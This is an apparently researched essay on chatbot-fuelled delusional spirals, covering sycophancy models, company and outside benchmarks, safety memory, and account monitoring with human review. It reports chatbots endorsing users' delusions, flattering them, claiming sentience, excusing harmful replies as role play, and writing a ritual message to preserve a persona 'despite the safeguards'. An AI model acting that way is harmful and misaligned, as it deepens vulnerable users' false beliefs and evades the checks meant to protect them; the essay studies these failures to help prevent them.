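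In this model, correcting a false belief early takes far fewer accurate reports. When the user is 60% confident in the belief, one report brings them back to even odds. At just over 99%, it takes about twelve, and they would have to come from a chatbot that tends to support the false opinion, which the user by then nearly always expresses. The doctor, the family and the company's reviewers would usually get involved at that late stage.

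Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, to separate the effects of flattery from those of invention. It caused some spirals, but with an unsuspecting user it caused significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate above zero. The table shows the results for their two remedies, truthful reports and a warning to the user, separately and together.

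| Chatbot | User | Spirals that remained |
|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence | Unsuspecting | Significantly more than with an impartial chatbot from π = 0.1 upwards; half of all conversations at π = 1 |
| Reports only true facts | Unsuspecting | Fewer, but still significantly more than with an impartial chatbot from π = 0.1 |
| May invent evidence | Warned about sycophancy | Far fewer; significantly more than with an impartial chatbot only from π = 0.1 to 0.5 |
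| Reports only true facts | Warned about sycophancy | Still few, but significantly more than with an impartial chatbot from π = 0.2 |

The warned user starts out not knowing how sycophantic the chatbot is and infers it from the replies. If the chatbot flatters nearly all the time, the user soon notices, ignores it and stays close to 50%. The user is most at risk when the chatbot flatters less often and is informative enough to seem worth listening to. The truthful chatbot did more harm to the warned user than the one that invented facts, probably because selective use of true facts is harder to detect than repeated convenient inventions.

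If a company cuts its model's sycophancy from, say, 80% to 40%, unsuspecting users are much safer, but wary ones may be at slightly more risk than before because they no longer recognize the sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues conclude that developers should address sycophancy directly, because fact-checking and warnings only reduce the harm it does. Only the company can do that for a closed model.

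### What the companies' own tests found

The best-known result comes from OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5. On more than 1,000 challenging mental health conversations, the share of replies that met the company's guidelines rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that an AI grader checks each reply for anything the company's policy disallows when a user shows signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the choice of cases partly accounts for the old model's 27% and may account for some of the rise.

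Clinicians saw a smaller improvement, judging that the updated model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. This doesn't conflict with the other result, which used the August version of GPT-5 as its baseline, but a 39% drop still leaves 61% of the undesirable replies. The clinicians also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. The 92% score therefore measures agreement with OpenAI's guidelines more precisely than clinicians can identify the right reply. OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations, but that test concerned self-harm and suicide.

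Among later models, GPT-5.2 Instant beat that 92%, but some others fell short of it. The table combines scores from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 and its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which introduces results from a simulated user. "Instant" models answer at once, while "Thinking" models reason first. OpenAI revises these tests over time, so small differences between cards mean little.

| Model | Set conversations | Simulated user |
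|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 0.273 | – |
| GPT-5, October 2025 | 0.926 | – |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.883 | 0.818 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.684 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.915 | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | – | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | 0.999 |

In one respect, the simulated user is a better test than a set conversation, in which the model writes one reply to a history that somebody else produced. The simulated user is a program that plays a difficult user over an extended conversation and reacts to what the model says, and a grader checks every reply. The score is the share of replies that break no policy. If lapses were independent, a score of 0.999 would still mean that about one in ten 100-reply conversations contained a lapse. In practice, lapses probably cluster in a few conversations.

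The table also shows how unevenly a safeguard can work across one company's products. GPT-5.1 Thinking broke policy in almost a third of the hard conversations, while GPT-5.1 Instant did so in about an eighth. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), GPT-5.1 Thinking's rate was an improvement on GPT-5 Thinking's. A user's protection depended on which model answered, which is one reason OpenAI switches some sensitive conversations to another model.

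OpenAI checks these results against live traffic by giving different users different versions of the model, but relevant messages are rare. It estimates that about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a trial of a million messages would contain roughly a hundred, and perhaps only a handful of bad replies to them. For GPT-5.1 Instant, the live results pointed to a slight improvement and the set conversations to a slight decline, but neither difference was large enough to worry about.

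OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests that come closer to the problem of gradual escalation. Typically, no single message in the test conversations reveals that the user may intend harm, so the model has to recognise it from the whole conversation. OpenAI runs the tests with and without the safety summaries it carries over from earlier chats. Astra improved significantly on these tests, but they cover self-harm and violence rather than false beliefs. The obvious test for Nora's case would be a version in which someone's conviction grows by small steps, and it could use much the same method.

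In Anthropic's audits, an auditor model plays out a worrying scenario with the model under test over dozens of exchanges, and another model judges the transcript. The three Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than their predecessor, Opus 4.1, on both sycophancy and encouragement of user delusion. These scores are relative, so they show a large improvement but not how often Claude still encourages a delusion. Outside researchers have tested a newer model, Opus 4.7, on real conversations.

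### DelusionEval

That outside test is DelusionEval, in which Moore and colleagues used the chat logs of 18 people who had come to psychological harm. They split the logs into windows of up to 20 messages and selected 589 because the original chatbot behaved badly in them. After each user message, the model under test received the conversation as it had happened and wrote the next reply. The researchers scored that reply and discarded it, and the next round continued from the original chatbot's reply. The test therefore measures how a model responds when it takes over another chatbot's delusional conversation partway through.

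Another model, GPT-5.1, judged the replies for 16 behaviours. Its verdicts are rough, since the method agreed with human raters about 78% of the time in earlier checks. Each column below comes from windows the researchers selected for the behaviour in question.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Gives the user grand significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 81.8% |
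| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 6.7% |

In the same conversations, Grok 4.20 endorsed a delusion about 50 times as often as GPT-5.4. This gap is somewhat encouraging because it shows that training can make a large difference even after a conversation has gone wrong. But it also means that relying on the model would protect users of some companies' models well and users of others hardly at all.

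Newer or larger models were not reliably safer. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the smaller Flash-Lite, and Qwen 9B did better than a Qwen model about forty times its size. Having GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering made no clear difference.

DelusionEval is also the main evidence that safeguards weaken as a real conversation gets longer. A hundred extra messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and the rate of behaviour that deepens a relationship with the user by about six, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about four. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy. These results are for GPT-5.4, the only model the researchers tested this way.

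The four-point rise needs careful interpretation because "delusional behaviour" is an average of four things: endorsing a delusion, claiming sentience, claiming abilities the chatbot lacks, and talking in metaphysical terms. For GPT-5.4, metaphysical talk dominates. It occurred in 41.1% of replies in the windows chosen for it, compared with 1.2% for endorsing a delusion. The rise could therefore be mostly extra talk about souls and cosmic purpose, which is worrying with some users but ordinary with others. The same model also became less likely to discourage violence as the conversation history grew, which is a much clearer reason for concern.

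### Why the tests disagree

The OpenAI and Stanford results are close on the narrow question of whether a model tells a deluded user that the delusion is true. GPT-5.4 did so in about one reply in a hundred in DelusionEval, and GPT-5.5 Instant broke policy in about one in a thousand with the simulated user. The models and tests differ, but both figures are very low. The results diverge on softer behaviour. In windows chosen for praise, GPT-5.4 affirmed the user in 61.7% of its replies, and most of that affirmation probably breaks no policy, though it may still help to build a Lattice.

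Another reason is that the tests differ in who wrote the earlier replies. With OpenAI's simulated user, the model under test writes its whole side of the conversation, so if it declines to name the Lattice on the second evening, it has no Lattice to elaborate on in the second week. In DelusionEval, it continues a conversation in which GPT-4o or another chatbot wrote the earlier replies. OpenAI's set conversations work in much the same way. OpenAI says they are typically very long and contain bad replies from past models.

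The choice of conversations also affects the results. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on excerpts that mostly came from GPT-4o, the rate of endorsing delusions fell from 85.4% to 36.7% without any new training. They expected a fall because they had picked the excerpts with the worst original replies, and a second attempt at a worst case usually turns out better. But the original chatbot may also have had instructions or memories that the test leaves out, in which case DelusionEval understates how badly today's products behave. A similar effect could have helped GPT-5 in October 2025, when OpenAI tested it on conversations where its predecessors had failed.

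Finally, a simulated user may not talk like a real one. Moore and colleagues found the real logs so particular to each person's life that simulations might struggle to produce similar ones. Much of the other research still depends on simulation. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), by Yeung and colleagues, introduced Psychosis-bench, which consists entirely of simulated conversations. Many models confirmed the delusions in it. SIM-VAIL, by Weilnhammer and colleagues (2026), simulates users with particular psychological profiles who talk with chatbots. It covers mental health in general, so a model's overall score is weak evidence of how it handles false beliefs. *Lost in Delusion*, by Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), uses simulated users who are both deluded and distressed to compare ways to reduce how much models reinforce delusions.

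Simulation lets researchers watch where a conversation goes, which replayed logs do not. Two chats of 20 replies might each contain four that endorse a false belief. In one, the four come at the start and the model then backs away. In the other, they come at the end. Both chats score 20%, but the first user has probably had some help and the second is in trouble. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots by Kirgis and colleagues, found that conversations with nearly the same average intensity of a behaviour differed greatly in how the behaviour developed from turn to turn.

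This is a strong argument for scoring the whole path of a conversation. A tester could record when the model first endorses the belief, whether it expresses more or less doubt as the user becomes surer, and whether it recovers after a lapse. None of the scores above does this. DelusionEval discards each reply before it can affect the rest of the conversation, and OpenAI's simulated user produces a full conversation that the published score reduces to an average. The audit also tested the same version of a model twice through the developer interface, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed, so a good score may be out of date within months.

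### Whether a model can correct its own course

The strongest objection to relying on the model is that it has usually been agreeing with the user for days before there is anything to notice. Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's own earlier messages strongly influenced whether it kept endorsing a delusion. In Brooks's case, two rival models that took over mid-conversation kept agreeing with him.

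Anthropic tested how well its models respond partway through a conversation by having them continue real conversations with older versions of Claude. When the subject was mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%. When the problem was sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%.

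The low figures exaggerate the failure somewhat, because Anthropic did not select conversations in which the older model behaved badly, and some may have needed no correction. But Haiku found something to correct in more than a third of the same conversations, and Opus evidently left much of that uncorrected. The contrast with suicide is more informative, because a message about suicide gives the model a clear signal to change direction, whatever it said before. When the model has been flattering a user about a theory of everything, it gets no such signal, and it has to contradict its own praise to correct the problem.

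Anthropic attributes the differences between its models to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back, but testers sometimes found this excessive, so it reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. That is reasonable for a product that most people use for ordinary work, but it means the strength of this safeguard depends on how much disagreement customers will tolerate.

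A model that notices a problem may still not act on it. Moore and colleagues read some of the reasoning that Qwen's larger model writes out before it answers, and found that it often excused a harmful reply by treating the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or role play. In one case it reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was alive through the user's love. A model can't rule this interpretation out, because many people do write stories with chatbots. But when Brooks asked ChatGPT whether the whole thing was role play, it answered no.

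A correction may also persuade some users less than the case for the model assumes. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), by Nicholls and colleagues, points out that the AI often becomes the subject of the delusion. Someone who believes that a conscious being is trapped inside the software could take a sudden change of tone as proof that the company has silenced it. The benchmarks can't show how users respond to different replies, because they score only what the model writes.

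The model also can't see what happens outside the conversation. It can't tell that Nora has stopped phoning her sister unless Nora mentions it, and Brooks's brother appeared in the chat only as Brooks described him. It can't ring Nora the next morning either. If she closes the chat after an unwelcome answer and opens a new one, a model with no memory of the old chat has only a retired surveyor's question about eleven stones to go on, and has to detect the problem from the beginning.

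## The case for memory: keeping a safety record across conversations

A delusional spiral usually spans more than one conversation. Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people, who had about 250 conversations each. Some very long conversations raised the average length to about 82 messages, but the median was 14, so the chatbot was often starting afresh with someone whose belief had been growing for weeks.

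Suppose that Nora opens a new chat each time she has a question about the stones:

- On 2 March she asks how likely it is that three boundary stones would line up by chance.
- On 9 March she gives the positions of eleven stones and asks for the ratios between the distances, "to bring out the design".
- On 16 March she wants help with the first page of a book about a message that somebody left in the landscape for the right person to find.
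- On 30 March she asks what a printer would charge for 2,000 copies, and whether she can take the money out of her pension early.

These are ordinary questions about probability, geometry, writing and money, and even a very good model would have little reason to object to any of them. But in four weeks Nora has gone from asking about chance to spending her pension on a message, and along the way she stopped mentioning chance. That change is the worrying part, and nobody can detect it from a single chat because it takes at least two dated observations. Better training can't solve this, since the model on 30 March doesn't have the information. Nora may not notice her own drift either, and her sister has heard only parts of the story.

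### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI already keeps a record of roughly this kind for other dangers. Its safety summaries, announced in May 2026, work in four steps:

1. A conversation contains signs of suicide, self-harm or an intent to harm others. The signs can be subtle, such as a request that looks ordinary alone but alarming beside an earlier one. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary.
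2. A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about what happened.
3. OpenAI stores the note for a limited time, separately from ordinary memory. It has not said how many days that is.
4. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT takes the note into account. It may then try to calm the situation, refuse to give details or suggest something safer.

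In tests that spanned several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI gave the summaries an average score of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with the summaries and those written without them.

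The two improvements are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the rates it started from. If ChatGPT had responded safely in 50% of the self-harm cases, a 39% improvement would bring it to about 70%, but if it had started at 20%, it would reach only 28%. OpenAI also changed the model's training, so the notes may account for only part of the improvement. The test conversations imitated high-risk situations, so they are a fair test of whether ChatGPT uses a warning once it has one, but they don't measure how often OpenAI writes a warning about someone who is not at risk.

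An average accuracy score of 4.34 could likewise mean that about two thirds of the notes had a small flaw and none had a serious one, or that five notes in six were perfect and the sixth was badly wrong. A small error may not matter much in a note about a suicide threat, because the right response is to take care anyway. Details matter more in a note about false beliefs, because "the user believes the stones carry a message" and "the user is writing a novel in which stones carry a message" call for quite different replies.

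The announced scope doesn't include false beliefs. OpenAI said it might later cover biology and cyber safety, but did not mention delusions. It doesn't appear to have extended the scope since. In late October 2026, its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* still limited the safety use of earlier context to "rare, high-risk situations". So the models' training on psychosis and mania can help a user within each chat, but no note carries over to the next.

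Some delusions could still lead to a summary if the user talks about hurting a supposed persecutor, though Stein-Erik Soelberg's public chats might not have included even that.

### When ordinary memory feeds the belief

Ordinary memory can work against the purpose of a safety record by carrying the user's story into each new chat as background. Forgetting used to limit this somewhat. According to *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, the original ChatGPT could draw on only about 3,000 words, so it lost the beginning of a conversation after a few exchanges. A user who wanted to continue a story had to keep retelling it.

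ChatGPT now remembers far more than it used to, and with less prompting. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, memory in April 2024 was a list of notes that ChatGPT mostly wrote when a user asked it to remember something. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which draws on past chats without any request. In June 2026, OpenAI began replacing the list with a stronger version of that process. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reports on a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries, which found that the chatbot had initiated most of them and that they often contained psychological or personal information.

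OpenAI wants memory to carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and stay current. All three are sensible for planning a holiday, but none of them concerns whether a remembered claim is true, and with a false belief each can go wrong:

- Useful context for Nora's next chat would include the Lattice.
- One of OpenAI's examples of a preference is "don't bring up Stan again". If Nora asked ChatGPT not to bring up her sister's objection again, a well-behaved memory would comply.
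- Staying current means replacing old information, as when a planned trip becomes a past one. "Nora wonders whether the stones line up by chance" would be out of date by 9 March, and that is the very entry a safety record would need to keep.

Allan Brooks's and Soelberg's chats both took a turn for the worse in May 2025, the month after dreaming arrived. That may be a coincidence. GPT-4o was already very agreeable, and an update OpenAI released on 25 April made it noticeably more so. But OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, before Brooks asked about pi, so it can't explain his case. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

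Better evidence came a few months later. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 38 US college students to use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks, and the students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, each ending with a version of "Was I wrong?". The accounts came from a Reddit forum whose members had decided the writer was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even suggest the user had done anything wrong.

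Each model answered under three conditions: with no background, with a student's full chat history, and with a memory profile that a program had condensed from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
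| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

A short profile had a much larger effect than the whole history it was drawn from, probably because it came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. If so, a safety note that came with an instruction to take care might not make a model more sycophantic, although the experiment did not test that. Some of the effect had nothing to do with the user, since adding unrelated conversations, mostly about factual questions and writing tasks, raised the rate by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

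In a second experiment, which used political explanations, the models' answers moved closer to a student's own views only when the models could work them out. The shift was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A memory profile presumably makes a user's views easier to work out.

None of the students was deluded, as far as anyone knows, and companies have since replaced all five models. GPT 5.1's result also shows that the increase is avoidable. But if having notes on a user makes a model 45 points less likely to find any fault with them, that model is poorly suited to telling Nora that her stones line up by chance.

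Memory also allows a single lapse to affect later conversations. In August 2026 Transluce, an organisation that tests AI systems, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of them, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult, so these are not everyday rates. But even at 2%, someone who had 250 conversations would have about five in which the model reinforced delusions or mania. With memory, the next conversation can start from what was said in any of those five instead of starting afresh.

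Some users create their own substitute for a memory provided by the company. One participant in the logs of Moore and colleagues asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, which the user pasted into several conversations and kept improving. The chatbot then told the user that the message had caused "emergent behavior". Other users devised rituals and coded messages to bring "their" chatbot into a new session and to check that it was still the same one.

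Switching memory off would not have ended these cases, and it could have made some of them worse. Many participants feared that somebody would erase a conscious being, and this fear seemed to fuel delusions about the companies. A chatbot that suddenly lost its memory would look much like that erasure. A pasted message, however, would be one of the easier things for a safety record to detect, because much the same text appears again and again.

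### What a record of belief change would hold

A useful record would need at least the claim itself, how certain the user was of it, whether the user would still consider other explanations, and what they had done because of it. For Nora's four chats it might look like this:

| | 2 March | 9 March | 16 March | 30 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Three stones may line up for a reason | Eleven stones form a design | The design is a message for one person | As before |
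| Certainty | Asks a question | States it | States it | Takes it for granted |
| Openness to doubt | Raises chance herself | Doesn't mention chance | Doesn't mention chance | Doesn't mention chance |
| Action | None | Maps more stones | Starts a book | Wants to spend pension savings |

The rows matter more than the columns because the warning sign is the change from left to right. Most of the cells, read alone, could describe a contented amateur historian.

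Morrin proposes that researchers measure much the same things in people who talk with chatbots: shifts in certainty, willingness to consider evidence against the belief, the urge to keep chatting, and later changes in sleep and behaviour. In the studies he has in mind, participants would answer questions about themselves. A company would have to infer the answers from chats about something else, which is much less reliable. For example, Nora didn't mention chance on 9 March, which might mean that she had ruled it out or only that she was busy measuring.

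Deciding when to start the record is harder. OpenAI writes a safety summary when something looks dangerous, but the most informative entry in Nora's record is the first one, from a day when nothing looked dangerous. A system that waited for a warning sign would start on 30 March, with no earlier entry for comparison. Logging every user's beliefs from the first chat would solve this, but keeping a file on everyone's opinions is a serious intrusion for the sake of catching something rare.

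A company could instead wait until a chat raises a concern, then have a program go back through that user's saved chats and reconstruct the sequence. No company appears to have announced this for false beliefs. The dreaming process already reads across many of a user's conversations to work out, for example, which underwater camera they own. A safety review would have to look for escalating false beliefs instead, and would need a different reader, preferably one that had taken no part in the chats. Far fewer people would end up with a record, and each record would go back to the beginning.

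The record should also include the reason the user became surer. If an archaeologist had written to Nora to confirm that someone laid the stones out on purpose, her growing confidence would be reasonable. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark that compares language models with and without searchable memory, includes a test of whether a model can tell belief changes based on evidence from those caused by pressure in the conversation. Keeping a safety record would require making the same distinction about a person, sometimes without access to the evidence, because the archaeologist's letter may never appear in a chat.

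The record should also note who introduced each idea, for the same reason. The chatbot named the Lattice. A summary reading "user believes in the Lattice" would present the chatbot's invention as Nora's symptom and reintroduce the name in the next conversation, where the model is likely to elaborate on it. A plainer note that omits the name would be safer, something like "more certain over four weeks that a pattern in local stones is deliberate; used to ask about chance and no longer does".

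With a safety summary, ChatGPT can refuse to describe a method of self-harm, but a question about printing costs contains nothing to refuse. The model could instead use such a note to remind Nora that she used to wonder whether the stones lined up by chance, and ask what changed her mind. She would then be reconsidering her own doubt rather than facing someone else's. Brooks expressed doubts repeatedly, so a model could have reminded him of them in the same way. It's unknown whether that would have worked on him, and nobody has tested the approach.

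### Where the record would fail

A wrong note can do more damage than a wrong reply because it lasts. If a program mistakes a novelist's plot for a belief, the model's replies may be too cautious for weeks, and any irritation the novelist shows could look like further resistance to doubt. Each additional chat also adds a chance of a false alarm. Users can review and correct what ChatGPT stores in ordinary memory, but OpenAI describes the safety use of context as separate from those controls.

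Users can also be wrong about the past. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with memory, includes questions about plausible events that are not in the chatbot's stored memory, to check whether it will claim to remember them. Nora might write that ChatGPT confirmed the message last week, and a sycophantic chatbot could agree even if it had not. A dated record would help if the model checked it before agreeing.

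The record is also likely to have gaps, including missing evidence against the false belief. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days, with some exceptions for security and legal obligations. But deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. If Nora deleted her chat of 2 March, the evidence that she once had doubts would be lost, while a memory of her research into the Lattice could remain.

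Temporary chats have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that they can use existing memories if the user chooses, but do not create or update any. Nora could discuss the Lattice in a temporary chat every evening for a month and add nothing to her memory. OpenAI may use safety context in temporary chats and may keep a copy of them for up to 30 days, so it could close part of this gap by including false beliefs in that context. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says that turning memory off does not stop the use of safety context either, which helps coverage but raises questions about consent. People can also use ChatGPT without signing in, which leaves no account to attach a note to.

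How long the record lasts also matters. One that expired after a month would have covered all of Brooks's spiral but only a fraction of Soelberg's. Some of the most important information also never appears in a chat. Morrin points out that psychiatry's highest-risk patients are sometimes those who say the least, so a user whose entries stop may have recovered or become much worse.

Finally, a company's record covers only its own chatbot. Some companies hold much more data about a user than others. Jain and colleagues note that Gemini can draw on a user's entire web search history, and the Meta AI app on activity from Facebook and Instagram. Neither would help if Nora asked ChatGPT about the stones, another chatbot about the book and a third about her pension. She could paste the story from one chatbot into the next, as the participant with the ritual message did, but none of the notes would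 be transferred with it.

Companies could prevent this by sharing their records, but that would considerably reduce users' privacy. It might also deprive users of the fresh assessment that a chatbot with no history can give, as Gemini did for Brooks.

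## The case for the company: monitoring accounts and human review

Brooks got a fresh assessment from Gemini only because he asked for one. A company can get a second opinion on its own chatbot's conversations without waiting for the user to ask. The chats pass through its servers, and it can check them with a separate program. That program would not have praised the user's ideas earlier, so it would have no reason to stay consistent with that praise or to keep elaborating on something like the Lattice.

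A company can also notice patterns that no single conversation would reveal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT knew them better than any human did and believed it was revealing deep secrets about the cosmos. One such email could have come from an eccentric, but so many together suggested that something about the product had changed. Only the company could reverse such a change for all users.

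The company also has the widest choice of responses. A chatbot can only change what it writes, and Nora's sister can only talk to her. OpenAI could remind Nora to take a break, switch her to a different model, have an employee read her chats, suspend her account or contact someone.

### From classifier to referral

If a company used all of these powers against false beliefs, Nora's case might go through six steps:

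1. A classifier scores each conversation for signs that a false belief is growing or that the chatbot is encouraging one.
2. A program combines those scores into one score for the account.
3. The account's score crosses a threshold.
4. The software responds automatically with a banner, a break reminder or a switch to another model.
5. If the score keeps rising, a trained employee reads the relevant chats.
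6. The employee leaves the account alone, restricts it, or refers the user to someone who can help.

No company appears to keep an account score for false beliefs, but a simple version shows why one would be useful. Suppose that each day's chats score between 0 and 1, and that the account's score is today's figure plus 90% of yesterday's account score. One evening that scores 1 takes an account from 0 to 1, and after a week of days that score 0, the account is back below 0.5. If Nora's chats score only 0.5 but she chats every evening, her account passes 3 on the ninth day. With a threshold of 3, the company would therefore flag Nora's account but not the account with one strange evening.

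It would miss Nora if she chatted once a week, because her score would never reach 1. A novelist who worked on a similar plot every evening would cross the threshold on the same day as Nora, so the first response needs to be harmless to a novelist.

OpenAI and Anthropic have described parts of a process that runs from account monitoring to human review, and people suing OpenAI have described other parts. Few of the steps are designed to address false beliefs.

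| Step | What companies do | Does it cover false beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | OpenAI estimates how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic scans Claude chats for suicide and self-harm, including in fiction. | OpenAI's partly, at least for measurement; Anthropic's does not |
| Account score | No known example | – |
| Banner or helpline | Anthropic's banner offers helplines and services in more than 170 countries. OpenAI has widened access to crisis hotlines. | Anthropic's does not; OpenAI's are for people in crisis |
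| Break reminder | OpenAI shows one in long sessions. | Yes, but only because it appears whatever the subject |
| Switch to another model | OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to safer models. | Probably, if the user shows signs of psychosis or mania |
| Human review | OpenAI reviews some accounts for violence and weapons. Anthropic reviews users who may be under 18. | No known example |
| Restriction | OpenAI closes accounts over violence or weapons. Anthropic closes those of confirmed minors. | No known example |
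| Referral | OpenAI may tell the police about threats to others, or a chosen contact about self-harm. | No |

Much less is public about Google and Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters. Neither appears to have described a chain of this kind for false beliefs. In October 2025, the essay *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* judged that Character.AI and similar role-playing services did not seem very interested in doing better. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued Google in February 2026, alleging that Gemini drew his son into an elaborate delusional world and eventually coached him through suicide.

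There is some evidence that the outside detector in the first step can work. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests a second model that rereads the whole conversation after each message and judges, in several independent passes, whether the user and the chatbot are developing a personal relationship. The evaluator was Claude Opus 4.1, a general-purpose model given special instructions, and the study suggests that models prone to forming such relationships can also detect them. This was a feasibility study about attachment, not false beliefs, but the same arrangement would suit detecting delusional spirals.

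A detector outside the chat also interferes less with other users' conversations. When Anthropic gave Claude memory in 2025, it added instructions to watch for signs of dependency, including remarks as ordinary as "talking to you helps". *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* argues that such instructions damage a wide variety of harmless conversations. If Anthropic needs to watch for unhealthy attachment, the essay suggests adding that check to the classifier that already screens chats for biological dangers. A classifier can be wrong about a user without changing the conversation, provided that nobody acts on the result too quickly.

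A break reminder is the easiest automatic step to defend because it requires no judgement about anyone's beliefs, but users can easily ignore it. Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day with ChatGPT for three weeks, so he would presumably have seen many reminders. OpenAI has not published evidence that reminders interrupt escalating false beliefs.

Switching models is more promising. In DelusionEval, where each model took over real delusional conversations partway through, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o did. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 could therefore have a large effect on the very next reply. The effect depends on the replacement, though, since two rival models went along with Brooks's beliefs when reporters put them into his conversation.

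Users may also resent the switch. OpenAI first tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 but reversed the decision after many people objected. It then began moving sensitive GPT-4o conversations to GPT-5, and *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* recounts that people hated that too. The change could also feed some users' delusions. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with bipolar and schizoaffective disorder, reportedly came to believe that he had met a conscious being inside OpenAI's software and that the company had murdered it by removing it (Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). Someone who believes this is unlikely to see a new model as a safety measure.

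### Adler's analysis of the Brooks transcript

The best evidence that OpenAI could have noticed a spiral comes from Steven Adler, who worked there for four years. Landymore explains in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that Adler, with Brooks's permission, analyzed the transcript using classifiers that OpenAI had developed in its research with MIT and released for anyone to use.

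*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes 25 such classifiers, each of which uses a language model to look for one emotional cue. A few first read the whole conversation for broad signs such as loneliness or compulsive use. Depending on what they find, 20 narrower ones then check the user's or the chatbot's messages for details such as pet names. Most conversations contain little emotion and don't need this second step, so OpenAI could run the classifiers on a large number of real chats. Cost alone is therefore a weak reason not to use such tools.

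Adler's published chart, which the Tech Justice Law Project reproduces in Brooks's complaint, covers one long conversation, titled "Chronoarithmic Time Travel", in which ChatGPT sent more than 200 messages. The classifiers flagged most of them. When Brooks was considering pressing his warnings harder on the US National Security Agency during this conversation, ChatGPT told him that his instinct was "dead on".

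| What the classifier looks for in the chatbot's message | Share of messages flagged |
|---|---|
| Affirming that the user is unique | 90.9% |
| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% |
| Over-validation | 83.2% |
| Constant positivity | 81.8% |

Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the over-validation but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied, without mentioning classifiers, that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress and begun encouraging users to take breaks.

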